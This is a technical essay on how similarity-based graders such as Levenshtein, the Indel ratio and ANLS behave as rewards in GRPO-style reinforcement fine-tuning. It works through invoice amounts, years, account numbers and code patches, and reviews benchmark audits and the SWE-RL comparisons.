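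Leaving out a character can also raise the expected score. Suppose a smudge hides only the 3 in "$4,350.00". Writing "$4,50.00" scores 16/17, or 0.941, for certain. Guessing the missing digit scores 1 if the guess is right and 0.889 if it is wrong, so guessing is better on average only if the chance of being right is above 8/17, or about 47%. In general, an extra character that matches with probability p adds an average of 2p to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom, so it raises the expected score only if p is more than half the ratio the answer would have without it. Levenshtein similarity does not reward leaving the digit out, since a missing digit and a wrong digit each count as one edit.

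If a compromise and all the possible answers have the same length, hedging can raise the average score only when the model gives every answer a probability below one half. This follows from the triangle inequality, which edit distances obey. Let a be the most probable answer, c the compromise, and d(a, c) the edit distance between them. Switching from a to c adds d(a, c) edits whenever a is right and saves at most d(a, c) edits whenever another answer is right. The savings can therefore outweigh the losses only if a is right less than half of the time. The questions that meet this condition are likely to be the hard ones, for which customers have the most reason to want partial credit.

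### The same choice in speech recognition

Speech recognition researchers studied this problem in the 1990s. A speech recognizer assigns probabilities to many possible transcripts of a recording. Choosing the most probable transcript minimizes the chance of making any error. But the field usually measures performance by word error rate, the Levenshtein distance counted in words rather than characters and divided by the length of the reference. The most probable transcript doesn't always have the fewest expected word errors.

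In *Explicit Word Error Minimization in N-best List Rescoring*, Stolcke, Konig and Weintraub (1997) chose the candidate with the lowest expected word error from a list of the recognizer's best candidates. This improved recognition on two collections of spontaneous speech. They expected the mismatch between minimizing sentence error and minimizing word error to matter most where error rates are high, which fits the one-half limit on hedging.

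The general method is minimum Bayes risk decoding. In the notation of Xu, Povey and colleagues (2010), in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding and System Combination*, the risk of a transcript W is

R(W) = Σ P(W′|X) · L(W, W′),

where X is the recording, the sum runs over the possible true transcripts W′, and L is the edit distance. The decoder looks for the W with the lowest risk. For strings of one fixed length, minimizing this risk with characters in place of words is the same as maximizing expected Levenshtein similarity.

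Xu and colleagues illustrate decoding that minimizes expected word errors with a recognizer that gives "A B C" probability 0.4 and "A D X" and "A D Y" 0.3 each. These sentences have 1.2, 1.1 and 1.1 expected word errors. "A D C" has the fewest, 1.0, although the recognizer gives it no probability. Similarly, if a model gives 1948 probability 0.4 and 1966 and 1976 0.3 each, 1946 has the fewest expected digit errors, although the model gives it no probability. Xu and colleagues note that this kind of decoding generally gets more sentences wrong, and they warn against tuning too closely to a metric that may only be a proxy for the risk that matters.

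In speech transcription, it is often worth choosing a less probable sentence to get more words right. *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, by Mangu, Brill and Stolcke, gives an example in which a speaker says "I'm doing fine". The most probable transcript, "I do inside", gets all three words wrong. "By doing fine" is less probable (0.11 against 0.16) but has more expected correct words (1.22 against 0.79), and only its first word is wrong. A reader could probably work out from it what the speaker meant. Mangu and colleagues consider edit distance the more relevant measure for many applications because it gives credit for the parts of a sentence that are right.

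Three correct digits of a founding year don't help a reader in the same way, and neither do eight correct characters of an amount. *LVCSR rescoring with modified loss functions* (Goel, Byrne and Khudanpur, 1998) formulates the decoding method for a general loss function, of which word error is one case. If the loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for any other, the same method selects the most probable answer. The hedge in the year example comes entirely from using an edit distance as the loss.

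### Whether a model would find these answers

These calculations give the score an answer would earn if the model produced it. Whether the model learns to produce such an answer depends on the references and on what the model samples during training.

A model can gain by copying wording only if the reference answers share wording. When a customer stores bare values and prompts for bare values, there is almost no template to copy. In "$4,350.00" the template is just the dollar sign, the comma and the decimal point, which gives a floor of 3/9, and a year has no fixed wording at all. Answers to such prompts also tend to be about the right length already. The template floor and the length ceiling therefore matter little here, but near-miss credit and the incentive to hedge remain.

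Hedging is harder for a model to learn than for a speech decoder to carry out. The decoders in these papers search for the string with the lowest expected error, whereas reinforcement fine-tuning can only reinforce answers that the model samples. A model that splits its probability among the three years above would rarely write "1946", because the most likely digit after "194" is 8, so the compromise might never appear in training.

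"1966" will appear in roughly three samples out of ten, and it already has a higher expected similarity than "1948". So the model could drift from its most probable answer to a less probable one without ever producing the impossible year. Its accuracy on such questions would fall from 40% to 30% while its average score rose from 0.700 to 0.725. This gain is small enough that sampling noise might hide it. It exists only as an average over many prompts that look equally ambiguous to the model, since each prompt has a single stored reference. If the model memorized the answers to its training prompts, it would gain nothing by hedging on them.

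## How near-miss scores become training updates

Reinforcement fine-tuning usually compares an answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt, so the effect of a near miss's score depends on what else the model sampled. The direction and relative size of a single update are easy to calculate for a small group of answers, but this calculation can't predict a whole training run.

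### The group-relative advantage

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that Seekr uses. If the G answers to a prompt have scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the G scores. Training makes an answer with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely, and a larger advantage has a stronger effect. Every token of an answer gets the same advantage, including the tokens of its chain of thought. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can change an answer's probability and penalizes drift from an earlier copy of the model, but neither changes the sign of an advantage.

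A common variant leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so the advantage is r_i − mean(r). Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) because the division gives extra weight to questions on which the scores barely differ. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), dividing by a very small standard deviation can also make the updates unstable.

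Customers of a hosted service may not know which formula applies to them. OpenAI mentions only "policy-gradient updates" and doesn't define an advantage. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* names GRPO, as Seekr does, but a service that uses GRPO may or may not keep the division.

OpenAI saves a checkpoint at each validation step and keeps the three with the highest average validation score, so near-miss credit can affect this choice whatever training algorithm is used. Suppose the reference answers are 20-digit account numbers. A checkpoint that gets one digit wrong in every number averages 0.95, so it would rank above one that gets 90% of the numbers exactly right and returns nothing for the rest, which averages 0.90.

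### Two exact answers and six near misses

Suppose the model samples eight answers for one of these account numbers. Two are exact and score 1.0. The other six each have one wrong digit and score 0.95. The mean is 0.9625 and the standard deviation is 0.0217, so GRPO gives the exact answers an advantage of +1.73 and the near misses an advantage of −0.58.

An exact check would score the same answers 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The advantages would again be +1.73 and −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale of the scores, so the advantages in this group are the same whether the wrong answers all get 0, 0.95 or 0.999.

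Bay and Yearick (2026) analyze right-or-wrong scores in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. They prove that if k of the G answers are right, the GRPO update is √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the average direction that favors the right answers and the average direction that favors the wrong ones. The factor is 0.433 for two right answers in eight and peaks at 0.5 for an even split. Scores of 1.0 and 0.95 produce the same advantages as 1 and 0, so they also produce the same update.

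Without the division, the exact answers get +0.0375 and the near misses −0.0125. The gap is 0.05, compared with 1 under an exact check, so the update is a twentieth of the size. A higher learning rate would enlarge the updates for every prompt by the same factor, so prompts with wide gaps between scores would still dominate training. With a similarity reward, a wide gap may come only from a difference in wording or length.

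Keeping the division by the standard deviation, however, can magnify meaningless score differences. If seven answers are "$4,350.00" and the eighth is "4,350.00", which scores 0.941 because it lacks the dollar sign, GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38. A normalized exact-match check would score all eight the same, so the group would produce no update.

Matching an exact check also requires all the wrong answers to have the same score. If a rambling reply that scores 0.30 replaces one of the six near misses, the mean drops to 0.881, below the near misses' score. The advantage of the remaining five changes from −0.58 to +0.31, so training reinforces them even though they are wrong. The exact answers get +0.54 and the rambling reply gets −2.63.

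If the five remaining near misses are all the same wrong number, its probability may grow by a larger factor than the right answer's. This happens in the simplest model of training, which adjusts each distinct answer separately, because the wrong number's five advantages total 1.56 and the two exact answers' total 1.08. The effect should be temporary if the model soon stops giving rambling answers, because the near misses will then fall below the average again. It could last much longer on prompts where some answers keep failing badly.

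### Right answers in different wording

The next group uses the sentence "The total amount due is $4,350.00." as its reference. The scores are the Indel ratios from the previous section for the sentence with the right amount, the same sentence with every digit wrong, and the amount alone.

| Answer | Number sampled | Score | GRPO advantage | Without the division | GRPO advantage if the grader checks only the amount |
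|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right amount in the sentence | 2 | 1.000 | +1.09 | +0.183 | +1.29 |
| Wrong amount in the sentence | 5 | 0.824 | +0.04 | +0.007 | −0.77 |
| Right amount on its own | 1 | 0.419 | −2.37 | −0.398 | +1.29 |

Training pushes down the bare amount, which is a right answer, harder than any other answer in the group and leaves the five wrong ones almost untouched. Skipping the division by the standard deviation makes all the advantages smaller but keeps their order. An exact-match check on the raw text would also push the bare amount down, but its advantage would be only −0.58, the same as for the wrong answers.

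A customer who wants the full sentence may not mind if the model stops giving the amount alone. Once every answer uses the sentence, the scores will differ only because of the amounts, and answers with the wrong amount will get negative advantages. But the update also affects the reasoning behind each answer. On balance it favors misreading the invoice, since the advantages add up to −0.20 for the three answers that read it correctly and +0.20 for the five that misread it.

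GRPO's original formula may make the imbalance worse for models that answer without a chain of thought. Liu and colleagues point out that because the formula averages over the tokens in each answer, a short answer with a negative advantage takes a larger penalty per token than a long one. The effect is small for a reasoning model, because a few extra words in the final answer add little to the total length.

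### When no sampled answer is right

Suppose the reference is just "$4,350.00" and all eight answers are wrong. An exact check gives every answer 0, which is also the mean, so there is no update. The Indel ratio still gives the answers different scores, so there is an update even though none of them is correct.

| Answer | Likely error | Number sampled | Score | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
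| $4,850.00 | One digit misread | 3 | 0.889 | +1.21 |
| $4,027.78 | The amount before tax | 4 | 0.556 | −0.50 |
| $9,182.67 | A figure from elsewhere on the invoice | 1 | 0.333 | −1.63 |

Training pushes the model towards the wrong answer that looks most like the reference. This is also the best argument for a smooth score, because the model that wrote "$4,850.00" had probably found the right line on the invoice. If it learns to use that line more often, it may eventually sample the reference answer, "$4,350.00", which will then have the highest score in its group.

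An exact check can't give near misses partial credit, so on hard tasks it may give the model very little to learn from. If each answer is right with probability p, all G answers are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is 66% when the model succeeds one time in twenty and 99% when it succeeds one time in a thousand. The customer pays for all the samples in these groups, but they produce no update. At p = 0 there is never any update, so reinforcement learning can't improve the model, as Liu and colleagues note.

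Bay and Yearick estimated how often a group of answers produces no update on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems. They used the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open-weight model, over 64 attempts at each problem. With groups of eight, they calculate that 44% of problems would produce no update on average. This figure overstates how often partial credit could help, because it includes groups in which every answer is right and there is little left to learn. But the model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems.

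Larger groups and resampling can make an exact check more useful without changing how it scores answers. With groups of 64 instead of eight, the chance that a model with a 5% success rate gets every answer wrong falls from 66% to under 4%. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose answers all score the same and samples replacements. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 prompts, each reduced to a single success probability, DAPO's method raised success on the hardest quarter of prompts faster than either GRPO or the version without the division, but it took 3.5 times as many samples. Both larger groups and resampling require more computation, and neither helps if the model never gets the answer right.

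### When a near miss is a step towards the answer

Partial credit helps if making the near miss more likely also makes the right answer more likely. A simplified version of the invoice task shows when this happens. Suppose the model first chooses a line on the invoice and then reads a smudged digit, and training adjusts the two choices separately. When the model chooses the right line, it reads the digit correctly with probability s. On average, training pushes the model towards a choice in proportion to how much that choice raises the expected score.

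Let s be the chance of reading the digit correctly. Under an exact check, choosing the right line raises the expected score by only s, because an answer from that line scores nothing if the digit is wrong. With the Indel ratio, an answer with a misread digit scores 0.889 and the amount before tax, which is on the wrong line, scores 0.556, so the gain becomes s + 0.889(1 − s) − 0.556. If s is 0.05, the gain is 0.339 instead of 0.05, and the push towards the right line is nearly seven times as strong.

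However, the push towards the right digit is weaker. Reading the digit correctly raises the similarity score by 0.111, from 0.889 to 1, whereas it raises the score under an exact check by 1. Similarity scoring therefore speeds up learning to find the line but slows learning to read the digit to a ninth of the rate under an exact check. GRPO's division wouldn't correct this imbalance, since it rescales both pushes within a group by the same factor.

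Even the reward for choosing the right line depends on how much the number on the wrong line happens to differ from the correct total, because the grader scores only the text of the answer, not which line it came from. If the amount before tax were "$4,050.00", it would score 0.889, the same as the misread total. Choosing the right line would then raise the expected score by only 0.111s, a ninth of the increase under an exact check.

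Software patches are a better candidate for partial credit because finding the fault is a real part of fixing it. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to fix reported bugs and scored each patch by its textual similarity to the one the developers had accepted. They chose this reward because running real projects' code takes substantial resources and many projects lack a ready environment for it. The prompt contained whole files, including some that needed no change, so the model had to locate the fault before it could repair it. A patch records the lines it changes, so a patch to the right place will usually share text with the reference even if the new code is wrong.

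The score is still a rough guide to progress. A patch with one reversed comparison may nearly match the reference yet fix nothing, while a correct repair written another way scores low. Wei and colleagues also gave −1 to badly formatted answers, and this penalty can have the same effect as the rambling reply in the account-number example. They sampled 16 answers per problem, so if 15 patches score 0.4 and the other answer gets −1, the mean is 0.3125 and all 15 patches have positive advantages, whether or not they work.

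Transcribing each word of speech is a separate task, so a model that gets nine words out of ten right has recognized most of what the speaker said. If different samples make mistakes in different places, the correct words recur across the high-scoring answers, and training reinforces them more than any particular mistake.

A model usually has to find an account number rather than build it up piece by piece. German account numbers in the international format begin with the same country code, and those at the same bank also share an eight-digit bank code. If an invoice shows two accounts at one bank, the wrong one matches the right one in at least 10 of 22 characters. Rewarding that match teaches the model to pick the wrong account. If the model finds the right account but miscopies a digit, the task is closer to transcription, and credit for the other digits could help it learn to copy.

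### The theorem on added rewards

Reinforcement learning researchers have long used extra rewards for partial progress, which is called reward shaping. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a certain kind of extra reward never changes which behavior is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) restates the theorem and examines the case where a task ends.

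The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s that the learner can be in. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Most of these terms cancel over a sequence of moves, since each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After N moves, the total extra reward is γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0). The starting potential Φ(s_0) is the same whatever the learner does, so it can't affect the choice of behavior. The final potential Φ(s_N) can, because different actions lead to different endings.

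Grześ gives an example with two possible endings, one with a reward of 100 and one with a reward of 0. If the zero-reward ending has a potential of 1,000 and the other has a potential of 10, the learner does better by choosing the zero-reward ending whenever γ is above 10/99. For tasks that end, the guarantee holds only if the potential is zero at every possible ending.

Near-miss credit breaks this condition. Suppose the exact check is the true reward and each partly written answer is a state. A similarity grader adds 0.889 when the model finishes with "$4,850.00" and 0.556 when it finishes with "$4,027.78", so the two endings have different potentials. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the best answer under the exact check remains the best under the similarity grader. It does remain the best if the model can determine the amount and only one form of it is correct. But in the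 founding-year example from the previous section, the best answer under an exact check was "1948", and the similarity grader made the impossible "1946" a better choice.

A grader could satisfy the theorem by rewarding similarity as the model writes and subtracting that reward at the end. With γ = 1, the answer "$4,850.00" would gain 0.889 during writing, lose 0.889 at the end and get 0 from the exact check, for a total of 0. The right answer would gain 1, lose 1 and get 1 from the check, for a total of 1. Both totals equal the exact check's scores. Since GRPO in its usual form uses one total per answer, the group with no right answer would again produce no update.

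Temporary rewards can help only if the algorithm gives different steps of an answer different credit. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that does this by scoring each reasoning step and basing a token's advantage on the rewards for the steps from that point on. However, it subtracts the group's average from each step's reward before adding the rewards up, so the temporary rewards cancel equally for all answers only if the answers have the same number of steps.

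## How well similarity scores separate right answers from wrong ones

The calculations so far used invented answers. Researchers who test document-reading models have scored real answers by edit distance since 2019, and some have compared the scores with other judgments. These comparisons can show how a metric ranks existing answers, but not what a model would learn to write if the metric became its reward, because training changes the answers.

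### A metric for misread signs

Biten, Tito and colleagues (2019), in *Scene Text Visual Question Answering*, collected 31,791 questions about text in photographs, such as what a red sign says or what bananas cost per kilogram. To answer, a system has to choose the right piece of text and then read it correctly. An exact check gives 0 to a system that finds the right sign but misreads one letter, the same as to one that picks the wrong sign. Biten and colleagues wanted a lighter penalty for misreading, so they proposed average normalized Levenshtein similarity (ANLS):

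ANLS = (1/N) Σ max_j s(a_ij, o_i)

N is the number of questions, o_i is the system's answer to question i, and the a_ij are the accepted answers to that question. The score s is the Levenshtein similarity if it is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Biten and colleagues reason that a system that gets half of the answer wrong has probably chosen the wrong text, while smaller differences come from misreading the right text.

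Partial credit for near matches works fairly well for words. If the sign says "Stop" and the system writes "St0p", the score is 0.75, and a reader can still tell what the sign says. Numbers don't have this redundancy. If the bananas cost "$11.98", the answer "$17.98" scores 0.83. The error may be a recognition slip, which the metric is meant to forgive, but "$17.98" is also a plausible price, so a reader can't notice the error from the answer alone. Forgiving the slip makes sense in a benchmark meant to measure reasoning apart from character recognition, but a company that pays invoices needs the model to get both right.

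The cut-off also fails to reject wrong choices when the candidates share a format. In the invoice example, the amount before tax is the wrong choice, but its similarity of 0.58 is above the cut-off. Another question in the dataset asks for an exit number and accepts "2" or "Exit 2". The wrong answer "3" scores 0, but "Exit 3" scores 0.83.

The *ICDAR 2019 Competition on Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2019) used ANLS as its metric, and benchmarks for whole documents then adopted it. *InfographicVQA* (2021) justifies the cut-off by arguing that an answer beyond it is very unlikely to be a recognition error. An answer within the cut-off may still be another kind of error. *Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation (DUDE)* (2023) adapted the metric to unanswerable questions, and *ANLS* (2024) introduced ANLS\*, a version that also covers extracted records and more complex outputs.

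ANLS is still in use, sometimes with a description that overstates what it measures. It is based on edit distance, which takes no account of meaning, yet *ViInfographicVQA* (2025), a benchmark of Vietnamese infographics, says that ANLS "credits near-matches while penalizing semantically incorrect answers".

### What human judges preferred

The most direct test of ANLS against human judgment comes from Nourbakhsh, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *Where is this coming from?*. They took pairs of answers from two models to the same question, and kept only pairs that ANLS and their own replacement metric ranked in opposite orders. Three researchers, who also saw the reference answer, chose which of the two should score higher. At least two of them agreed on 180 pairs from three benchmarks, and on each benchmark their choice mostly matched the replacement's ranking.

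The table gives the five pairs that Nourbakhsh and colleagues print as samples, with the scores they report.

| Reference answer | Answer that ANLS prefers | Score | Other answer | Score | Judges' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-29 year olds | 18-24 year olds | 0.93 | 18-29 group | 0.53 | 18-29 group |
| thursday 22 october | saturday 24 october | 0.74 | thursday | 0 | thursday |
| 1,000 i.u. plus basic requirements | basic requirements | 0.54 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
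| august 1, 1983 | August 1983 | 0.78 | The date of the letter is August 1, 1983. | 0 | Neither |
| 2.72 | 2. 72 | 0.80 | #infographic | 0 | 2. 72 |

The first row is a near miss like those calculated earlier, but a real model produced it. The last row counts in favor of ANLS, because the replacement gave 0 to "2. 72", the right number with a stray space, and the judges disagreed with that score. They sided with ANLS most often on the infographics benchmark, which also had the most misspelled numbers.

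The sample contains only disagreements, so it can't show how often ANLS ranks a wrong answer above a right one. It also doesn't isolate the treatment of numbers, because only a quarter of the replacement's score in the version the judges assessed comes from comparing the answers. The rest depends on how close the answer's position on the page is to the reference's.

The replacement metric scores words by Levenshtein similarity, requires numbers to match, and gives a mixed answer a weighted average of its two parts. When the reference answer is "up to 12 milligrams", ANLS gives 0.95 to the misreading "up to 1z milligrams". Nourbakhsh and colleagues report an ANLS of 0.58 for the correct answer "up to 12 mgs", though the standard formula gives 0.63. The replacement scores the correct answer higher, at 0.93, but a misread number in the right place still earns 0.75.

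Units remain a weak point. Nourbakhsh and colleagues chose to weight the number ten times as heavily as the text, after three annotators compared several weightings on 100 answers that mixed numbers and text. They want "12 ms" to lose credit against "12 mgs", since "ms" stands for milliseconds, but with this weighting it still scores above 0.95. They also accept numbers that differ by a factor of 100, a thousand, a million or a billion, to allow for percentages and for figures stated in thousands. For a dose, this would treat 5 mg and 5,000 mg as equal.

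One of their examples also shows why the formula behind a score matters. They report that ANLS gives "26" a score of 0.5 against "12" because the two share a digit. But turning one into the other takes two edits, and each string has only two characters, so the Levenshtein similarity is 0, while the Indel ratio is 0.5.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also point out that Biten and colleagues gave no validation study for the 0.5 cut-off. In their own test on 100 pairs, 0.3 worked best for deciding whether an answer referred to a particular passage in the document. Because that test measured whether the model found the right place, it doesn't support using 0.3 as a threshold for whether an amount is correct.

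### Long answers

When models began to write full sentences, ANLS also started to give low scores to answers that contained the right text but were too long. *Exploring the Capabilities of Large Multimodal Models on Dense Text* (2024) notes this problem and uses ANLS only if a separate accuracy check fails. Another variant, partial normalized Levenshtein similarity, compares the reference with only the best-matching part of the answer. *Scaling Beyond Context* (2025), a survey, describes it as more suitable for wordy output. Like RapidFuzz's partial_ratio, it removes the penalty for extra text before or after the match, even if that text is a digit that changes a dose.

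*Beyond Exact Match* (2026) applies a similar rule to product attributes and accepts any score of at least 80 out of 100. The rule accepts "Fiji" for "Fiji Natural Artesian Water", which is probably what a shop wants, but it would also accept "600 ml" for "500 ml". According to the study's subtitle, the evaluation method matters more than the choice of model. But a large gap between exact and fuzzy scores doesn't show which is closer to the truth. To find out, someone has to read the answers that the two methods grade differently, as Nourbakhsh and colleagues' judges did.

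A separate check on numbers helps only if it can overrule the fuzzy match. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) scores answers about Indian financial regulations in stages. It tries an exact match first, then accepts a token_set_ratio of at least 0.72, and then accepts an answer whose numbers match the reference's. As described, the number check can't reject an answer that has already passed. If the reference answer is "within 30 days", the answer "within 60 days" has a token_set_ratio of 0.93 and passes at the second stage. The study calls accuracy under this procedure "strict". It set the 0.72 threshold by inspecting 20 borderline cases and compared the results with thresholds of 0.65 and 0.80.

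For paragraph-length answers, edit distance may carry little information about correctness. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) compared ANLS with a judge's scores in 13 conditions, both on a 0–100 scale. ANLS ranged from 0.0 to 8.7, and the judged scores from 37 to 92. Qwen3.5-27B had a judged score of 91.8 and an ANLS of 0.0, while Gemma-3-12B had a judged score of 39.5 and an ANLS of 1.3. Removing the ANLS cut-off raised their similarity scores to 6.0 and 18.0, so Gemma still scored higher. This casts doubt on OpenAI's advice to use text similarity graders for open-ended responses, at least where the grader uses edit distance. The judge can make mistakes, but probably not enough to explain a reversal this large.

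### Averages and single answers

Similarity scores do better in some comparisons. *SCRIBES* (2025), which extracts facts from web pages, scored several methods both by character matching and by a language model's judgment of each fact, and reports that the two overall scores are correlated. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues rescored the top ten entries on DocVQA, a widely used document benchmark, eight entries changed rank, but mostly only slightly, and the old and new rankings were strongly correlated.

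These results are about averages over many questions. A model that reads documents well tends to give more exact answers, and its wrong answers tend to be closer to the right ones, so even a crude metric can rank good systems above bad ones. Reinforcement fine-tuning depends on comparing answers to the same prompt, where agreement can be much weaker. In the paragraph-length study, the correlation between similarity and the judge's score for individual questions never exceeded 0.34, and even this correlation compares answers to different questions. The pairs in Nourbakhsh and colleagues' study are closer to what a training algorithm compares. Similarity often ranked those pairs in the wrong order, although Nourbakhsh and colleagues chose them to show this.

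A more direct audit would change one digit, unit or name in each of a set of correct answers and compare the resulting scores with those of correct paraphrases. It would not show how often a particular model makes each error.

### Metrics chosen by field

Several recent benchmarks for structured extraction restrict edit distance to fields where a misspelling does little harm. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) let the schema that lists the fields to extract also specify how to score each one. In their example of a credit agreement, the ID has to match exactly, the principal may differ by rounding, and "ABC Corp" should count as "ABC Corporation". They argue that exact matching penalizes harmless variation, while fuzzy matching treats a critical identifier the same as descriptive text.

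The presets use exact matching for IDs and codes, a tolerance of 0.1% for amounts, a language model for free text, and Levenshtein similarity where typos are acceptable. The Levenshtein preset, called "fuzzy", passes a field at a similarity of 0.8. The codes for type 1 and type 2 diabetes have a similarity of exactly 0.8, so the wrong code would pass if someone used the fuzzy preset for that field.

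*EMemBench* (2026), a memory test for AI agents, chooses the scoring rule automatically. It uses patterns to recognize strings such as dates, phone numbers and web addresses, compares those directly, and applies ANLS to other strings. Patterns can't recognize drug names, so a name with wrong letters can still get partial credit.

*VAREX* (2026) uses normalized exact match as its main metric and also reports ANLS, to separate complete misses from minor formatting differences. Near-miss credit matters less in a secondary metric, but the ANLS score is still hard to interpret. When the reference answer is "$4,350.00", the wrong amount "$4,850.00" scores 0.889, while the correct "4350" scores 0 because its similarity of 0.444 falls below the cut-off.

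For numbers, a common alternative to edit distance is a numerical tolerance. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) extracts results from agricultural studies, converts units, and then accepts a value within 2% of the reference. The next table applies the 2% rule and Ferguson and colleagues' two thresholds to the amount "$4,350.00".

| Answer | Levenshtein similarity of at least 0.8 | Within 2% | Within 0.1% | Equal as a number |
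|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,850.00 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| $4,390.00 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| $4,353.00 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| 4350 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

A tolerance at least accepts small errors and rejects large ones, whereas edit distance treats all three wrong digits alike. A 2% error in a crop yield may be within the noise of the original measurement, but even a $3 error makes an invoice wrong.

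An unrelated benchmark with the same name, *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), allows no numerical tolerance. It standardizes dates and spaces and then, with a few exceptions, requires equality. Its ranking calls for some caution because the top product belongs to the researchers' own company. The paper lists confusion between similar dates, identifiers and amounts among the common failures, and notes that dense forms repeat such values in the same format. This suggests that near misses are routine extraction errors.

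Evaluations still differ in how strictly they score small errors. *AI-BAAM* (2025), which extracts data from Malaysian bank statements for credit scoring, uses exact matching for key fields but normalized edit distance for the transaction rows. One wrong digit in a 50-character row lowers its score by only 0.02. *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models* (2026) is stricter with academic records. It joins each course's field, name, grade and credits into one unit and requires an exact match after lowercasing, so a typo in the course name lowers the score as much as a wrong grade does.

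These benchmarks reflect how their designers think extraction should be scored, but they aren't evidence that training a model with the same rules would improve its extraction.

### When similarity is the hazard

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses string similarity to look for danger. When it reviews a proposed brand name for a prescription drug, it checks whether doctors, pharmacists or patients might confuse the name with that of another drug. Its software, called POCA, compares the proposed name with those in drug databases and combines a score for spelling with one for sound. FDA's *Best Practices in Developing Proprietary Names for Human Prescription Drug Products* (2020) divides the pairs into three groups:

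- 70% or more: highly similar
- 55% to 69%: moderately similar
- 54% or less: low similarity

According to the guidance, pairs of drug names involved in mix-ups are more similar than other pairs, so FDA expects a higher risk of confusion when the similarity score is high. For highly similar names, a difference in strength or dose often can't prevent a mix-up. FDA checks moderately similar pairs for other warning signs, such as the same first letter, a shared string of at least three letters, or overlapping doses. It doesn't treat any single test as sufficient, and it also runs small studies in which health professionals respond to the proposed name.

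The spelling score uses the longest common subsequence, as the Indel ratio does, but it adds other measures and gives extra weight to the first letters, so the two scales are not interchangeable. A grader would give "hydralazine" partial credit of 0.727 when the reference answer is "hydroxyzine", whereas a score that high on FDA's scale would put a proposed name in the riskiest group.

The readings differ because FDA knows it is comparing two different drugs, while a grader can't distinguish another drug's name from a typo, just as it couldn't distinguish "Joan" from "Jhon". A drug name can have many similar names. In one review, FDA compared a proposed name with others and found 265 that scored at least 55% overall, or at least 70% on spelling or sound alone.

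Even identical names can refer to different drugs. The guidance cites a patient who took digoxin instead of diltiazem because companies in different countries sold the two under the same brand name, Dilacor. A grader that compares only brand names would give full credit to that mistake, whether it used edit distance or exact matching.

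## What controlled training comparisons found

The metric audits scored existing answers. To find out what a model learns from a reward, researchers have to train the same model more than once, changing only the reward, and measure every result the same way. A few groups have done this for software repair, long written answers and short factual questions. Their results are most relevant to an invoice total when the task has a single correct value and the final test differs from the training reward.

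### Similarity against an exact match on patches

The strongest published case for a similarity reward is the bug-fixing model that Wei and colleagues trained at Meta. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for 1,600 steps, sampling 16 answers to each of 32 problems per step, about 819,000 answers in all. They scored well-formed patches with SequenceMatcher, from Python's standard difflib library. SequenceMatcher finds the longest run of characters that two strings share, repeats the search on either side of that run, and divides twice the number of matched characters by the combined length of the strings. Its score can't exceed the Indel ratio, because the matched runs form a common subsequence but not always the longest one.

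Wei and colleagues also trained a model with the same set-up but an exact-match reward, which gave 1 to a patch identical to the developer's and 0 to any other well-formed patch. The two models learned the required format about equally well, but the one rewarded for similarity repaired more bugs. The exact-match model's average reward was still about zero when training ended, so it almost never reproduced a developer's patch.

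The final test, SWE-bench Verified, was independent of both rewards. It consists of 500 real bug reports, and a patch succeeds if the project's own tests pass. When Wei and colleagues supplied the files that needed changing and allowed one attempt per problem, the similarity-trained model fixed 34.8% of the bugs, compared with 29.6% for a version with supervised fine-tuning and 5.4% for the original Llama model. The headline result of 41.0% comes from a longer procedure that samples 500 patches per problem and uses tests to choose among them.

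Much of the gain over the original model came from formatting. Before training, Llama produced well-formed answers to only 61 of the 500 problems, and 27 of those answers (44%) fixed the bug. After training on similarity, it produced 478 well-formed answers, and 174 of them (36%) fixed the bug. The first group may have contained easier problems, so the lower percentage doesn't mean the model got worse at repair. The exact-match variant is a better baseline than the original model because it also learned the format.

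An exact text match is a poor test of a patch because programmers can write the same repair in many ways. Suppose a function crashed on an empty list, and the developer fixed it by adding the first line in this table.

| Line added | Does it fix the bug? | Exact match | SequenceMatcher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if not items: return 0` | Yes | 1 | 1.00 |
| `if len(items) == 0: return 0` | Yes | 0 | 0.76 |
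| `if items: return 0` | No, the condition is reversed | 0 | 0.90 |

The similarity score ranks the wrong line above the second correct line, as it did with amounts. Over a whole patch, though, the score rewarded the model for finding the right place to edit, while the exact-match model got almost no feedback except on whether its format was valid.

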